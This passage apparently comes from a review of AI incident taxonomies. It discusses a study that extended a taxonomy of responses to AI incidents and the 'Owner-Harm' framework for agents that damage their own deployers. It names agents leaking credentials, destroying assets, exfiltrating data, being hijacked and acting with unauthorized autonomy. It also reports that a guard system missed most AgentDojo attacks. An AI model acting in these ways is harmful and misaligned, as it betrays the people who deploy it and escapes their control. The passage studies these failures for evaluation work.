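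Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, with one news article for each. GPT-5-mini extracted the actions that people or organizations took after the incident and found some in 6,902 articles. It then drafted categories for them without relying on the MIT taxonomy. The researchers compared these categories with that taxonomy and grouped everything that had no match.

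The result was four new categories: restrictions on a system or its use, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance or denial. The existing categories also gained two subcategories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support. Together, the additions account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels in the three datasets, or 40%.

The original frameworks advise organizations on what they should do, which explains why they had no category for lawsuits against a company, regulators' fines or a company's refusal to accept responsibility. Without a "no fit" option, coders could have put lawsuits under "User Rights & Recourse", the closest existing subcategory, which could have hidden the gap.

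The 40% figure overstates how much was missing, because some additions only divide existing categories more finely. For example, the MIT taxonomy already mentioned emergency shutdowns, which the new one counts as restrictions. Denial had no counterpart, but it accounts for only 288 labels, or about 1%. A category can therefore be absent and still have little effect on the no-fit rate.

Popchanovska and colleagues also applied the finished taxonomy to 50 articles not used to build it, and its categories were sufficient. But they had chosen the articles using keywords about language model failures, and several of the incidents were also in the three databases. They describe the result as supportive but not conclusive.

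#### Harm to the agent's owner

A "no fit" option would probably not have revealed the gap that Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, describe. They define an agent's owner as whoever deploys it, gives it access to resources and is accountable for what it does. An agent causes owner-harm if two conditions hold:

- U(state afterwards) < U(state before), where U measures how well a state serves the owner's interests
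- at least one of the agent's actions helped to cause the change

Zhang and Jiang argue that safety tests mostly concern crimes against other people. AgentHarm, for example, has 11 categories in which somebody uses an agent against a third party. Zhang and Jiang propose eight categories of owner-harm and compare them with four existing frameworks, including ToolEmu, which tests agents with tools that a language model simulates.

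| Category | AgentHarm | ToolEmu | OWASP LLM Top 10 | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Infrastructure exposure | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Privacy exposure | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inner circle leak | No | No | No | No |
| Asset destruction | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Exfiltration via tools | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Hijacking | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
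| Unauthorized autonomy | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

OWASP's list at least partly covers seven of the eight categories. The frameworks mostly lack a separate label for the victim. Coders would label a deleted database as a destroyed asset whether it belonged to the agent's owner or to a stranger. They would have no reason to choose "no fit", but nobody could tell from their labels how often agents harm their owners. To find a missing axis like this one, a tester could list the questions the taxonomy should help answer and try to answer them from the labels alone.

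The only category missing from all four frameworks is "inner circle leak", which covers commercially sensitive information such as client lists and merger plans. Even this gap is doubtful, because Zhang and Jiang's own category of privacy exposure includes confidential business data, so a leaked client list fits both. Their example is also weak, because Samsung employees pasted source code into ChatGPT themselves, without any action by an agent.

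Zhang and Jiang also tested whether a guard system that protects against crimes protects against owner-harm. Their system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm but only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo, which they treat as examples of owner-harm. A general language model with a simple prompt caught 62.7% on AgentHarm and 59.3% on AgentDojo, so the owner-harm cases were not much harder to recognize. The researchers attribute their system's failure mainly to rules written for AgentHarm's tools, such as shell commands, while AgentDojo's attacks use tools for sending money and email. Adding owner-harm to the list of categories would not have fixed those rules.
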